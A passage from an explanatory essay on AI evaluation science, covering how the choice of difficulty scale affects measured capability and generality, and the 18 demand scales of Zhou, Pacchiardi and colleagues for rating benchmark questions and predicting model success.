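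This comparison is weaker than it looks. The range of difficulties was narrow, and one group combined the answers of 1,472 people while another combined those of only 5 monkeys. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues think the design of the experiment may have caused the 0.92 correlation between capability and normalised generality. The networks were also much older than today's.

People did not come first every time. On another benchmark, simple learning programs were about as capable as people and more general.

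Across all thirteen comparisons in the paper, which also covered rats, apes, chess programs and video games, the correlation between capability and generality was usually close to zero. Only one was clearly negative, at −0.32. If greater capability usually reduced generality, we would expect more negative correlations. But most of these tests covered only one kind of problem, so they provide little evidence about whether a better surgeon tends to be a worse cook.

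### Difficult for whom

The one clearly negative correlation came from a test in which 419 programs tried to identify the species of 150 irises, from three species, using petal and sepal measurements. The correlation appeared when a flower was considered difficult if many of the ten flowers most similar to it belonged to other species. It disappeared when difficulty was defined by how many questions a decision tree, which sorts flowers through a series of questions, needed to classify the flower.

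| | Similar flowers | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| Most capable program | A neural network | A linear discriminant |
| Most general program | A hybrid of a decision tree and naive Bayes | A support vector machine |
| Average normalised generality | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Correlation of capability and generality | −0.32 | 0.11 |

The programs' answers were the same in both columns. The change of winner is not very surprising, since many of the 419 programs probably performed almost equally well. The change in the correlation is more serious, because a researcher who used only one definition might draw the wrong conclusion about whether more capable programs are less general.

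Changing the difficulty scale can change the results even if tasks stay in the same order. Hernández-Orallo acknowledged in 2018 that switching to a logarithmic scale changes capability, and it can also change the ranking by generality. Suppose no task is easier than 1, and one agent can keep accounts up to difficulty 2 and cook up to difficulty 4, while another reaches 8 and 12. Their spreads are 1 and 2, so the first agent, with the smaller spread, is more general. If each doubling of difficulty instead counts as one step, the limits become 1 and 2 for the first agent and 3 and about 3.6 for the second. The spreads are now 0.5 and about 0.3, so the second agent is more general.

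A perfectly sharp drop in success stays sharp however the tester stretches the difficulty scale, so stretching doesn't affect whether an agent counts as fully general. Reordering the tasks can, because any agent would count as fully general if the tester ranked every task it can do as easier than every task it can't. The tester therefore has to define difficulty without looking at the results of the agent being tested.

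Hernández-Orallo and colleagues recommend including some tasks so easy that every agent succeeds and others so hard that every agent fails. They also recommend deriving difficulty from the task itself, for example from its number of parts or the memory and computation it needs. Where they had no such measure, as with the video games, they based difficulty on how other agents had done. This can bring back the main weakness of the g factor. Adding a thousand copies of a strange program that solves only a few hard problems would make those problems look easy and lower the measured generality of every agent that can't solve them.

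The choice of difficulty scale matters especially when comparing people with AI. The Effective Altruism Forum post *recent progress on the science of evaluations* notes that systems able to do advanced mathematics may struggle with seemingly simpler tasks, such as playing Pokémon well. On a scale based on what people find hard, such a system fails easy tasks and so counts as less general. A scale based on how much information the player must track might rate a long game as harder than a short proof, which would make the system look more general. People's apparent advantage over machines may therefore come partly from using a human scale.

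All of these results concern what agents can already do. The learning criterion would need a different scale, where difficulty depends on how much teaching and practice the agent gets and what skills it has to learn first. For example, a robot can't learn to find food until it can recognise food. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues leave such a scale for later research, which they expect to take years.

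### Rating the demands of a task

To compare the difficulty of drafting a contract clause with that of finding a wiring fault, a tester needs a scale that applies to both. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) develops 18 such scales. Eleven cover general capabilities such as logical reasoning, verbal expression and understanding other minds, five cover areas of knowledge, and the last two cover how unusual a task is and how much work it involves. Each scale starts at 0, for a task that makes no demand of that kind, and the ratings currently stop at "5 or above".

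Each level is meant to represent roughly the same difficulty on every scale. As a rule of thumb, one person in *10^(l−1)* can solve a task at level *l*, so nearly everyone can do level 1, one person in 100 can do level 3 and one in 10,000 can do level 5. For knowledge, the levels roughly match stages of education, from elementary school to graduate school.

Zhou and colleagues admit that they have not properly calibrated the scales, and one of their examples shows the problem. In the Sally–Anne test, Sally puts a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the test-taker has to say where Sally will look for it. They suggest that this may be level 4 for understanding other minds. By the rule of thumb, only one person in 1,000 could solve a level 4 task, but most five-year-olds can solve this one.

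The researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on every scale. Its ratings agreed well with those of five people on a sample of 900 questions, though all five were co-authors of the paper. The researchers then gave the questions to 15 language models and drew a characteristic curve for each model on each scale. Each curve includes only questions on which no other demand is rated higher than the one being measured, so that other demands don't interfere. A model's ability on a scale is the area under its curve, like capability in the 2021 paper. This is normally also the level at which the model succeeds half the time.

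Unlike an average score, ability doesn't depend on the mix of easy and hard questions on the test. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B got 62% of the selected science questions right and had an ability of 4.3. If the test had contained hundreds of copies of every level 5 question, the model's average score would have fallen below 40%, but its ability would still have been 4.3.

The ratings also help explain why a model can do well on one test of reasoning and badly on another. A small reasoning model from DeepSeek had abilities between 4.2 and 4.5 in three kinds of reasoning. These were its results on four tests:

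| Test | Main demands | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Little reasoning | 90.5% |
| OlymMATH Easy | Moderately hard reasoning | 61.8% |
| GPQA | Easier reasoning, but a lot of scientific knowledge | 59.1% |
| OlymMATH Hard | Reasoning at levels 4 and 5 | 13.3% |

All four are supposed to test reasoning, but GPQA was harder for this model than OlymMATH Easy because of the science in it.

Among the 15 models, larger ones tended to know more. Models trained to reason step by step were better at logic and mathematics and, more surprisingly, at understanding other minds. In both families where the researchers compared sizes, the largest model was only slightly better than the second-largest. The weakest models did not reach 100% even at level 0, where the fitted curves begin, apparently because they often failed to follow instructions. They therefore could not be fully general at any level.

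These models are now old. The best of them, OpenAI's o1, already got 84% of the questions right, and very few good questions were at level 5 or above. The strongest models of late 2026 would probably exceed the top of the present scales.

### From demands to predictions

Researchers can predict whether a model will succeed at a task by comparing its abilities with the task's demands. In the 2025 preprint, Zhou and colleagues give the example of a system with four abilities at levels 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a task that demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system should fail because the task requires level 4 in the second ability and the system has only 2, a gap that averaging its abilities would hide.

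The researchers trained a statistical program to make such predictions from the ratings. Given one question that a model got right and one that it got wrong, the program gave the first a higher chance of success about 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On benchmarks it had never seen, the figure fell to 75%. Zhou and colleagues report in the supplement that a version using only three ratings still reached 74% on familiar benchmarks and 64% on new ones. Those ratings measured how unusual a question was, how long it was, and how hard it was to answer by guessing. Much of what made questions hard for these models therefore had little to do with reasoning or knowledge.

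The supplement also includes a simpler method that bears on how to combine abilities. It works out a chance of success for each demand separately and then combines the chances with a power mean, the family of averages that Fourati used for ability profiles. Of the three exponents the researchers report, 0.25 was best at distinguishing successes from failures:

| Exponent | Success ranked above failure |
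|---|---|
| 0 (geometric mean) | 73.8% |
| 0.25 | 75.7% |
| 1 (arithmetic mean) | 74.1% |

This slightly supports giving a weakness more weight than an ordinary average does, without letting it cancel every strength. However, the differences are small, and the best way to predict the answer to one question may not be the best way to summarize an agent as a whole.

Zhou and colleagues note that their profiles could be used to calculate a generality score, but they do not calculate one. The four abilities in the preprint's example have a mean of 2.25 and a standard deviation of about 1.1. That standard deviation would be the system's spread if each ability set a sharp limit on its own kind of task. A score based on all 18 scales would again depend on which scales were included. Five of them measure knowledge, so broad knowledge would count five times, while the ability to see or move would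 not count at all.

In *Scales++* (2025), other researchers use 16 of the scales to choose smaller sets of test questions, so that testing a model costs less. Rating the work in a whole occupation would connect difficulty with roles more directly. The scales build on an earlier project by Songül Tolan and colleagues, who recorded which of 14 capabilities various tasks need, including tasks from worker surveys and occupational databases. If the level needed for each capability were added, a tester could see whether an agent falls short of a paralegal's job in logic, in knowledge of the law or in judging what a client believes.

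The present scales cover only part of such a job. They apply to written tasks, and the published results all come from questions with short answers that a grader could mark right or wrong. Zhou and colleagues separate the difficulty of a task from its volume. Ten simple additions require no more mathematical ability than one, but they give a person or a machine ten chances to make a mistake. An agent that gets each simple task right 98% of the time, independently of the others, has a 13% chance of completing a hundred without an error.
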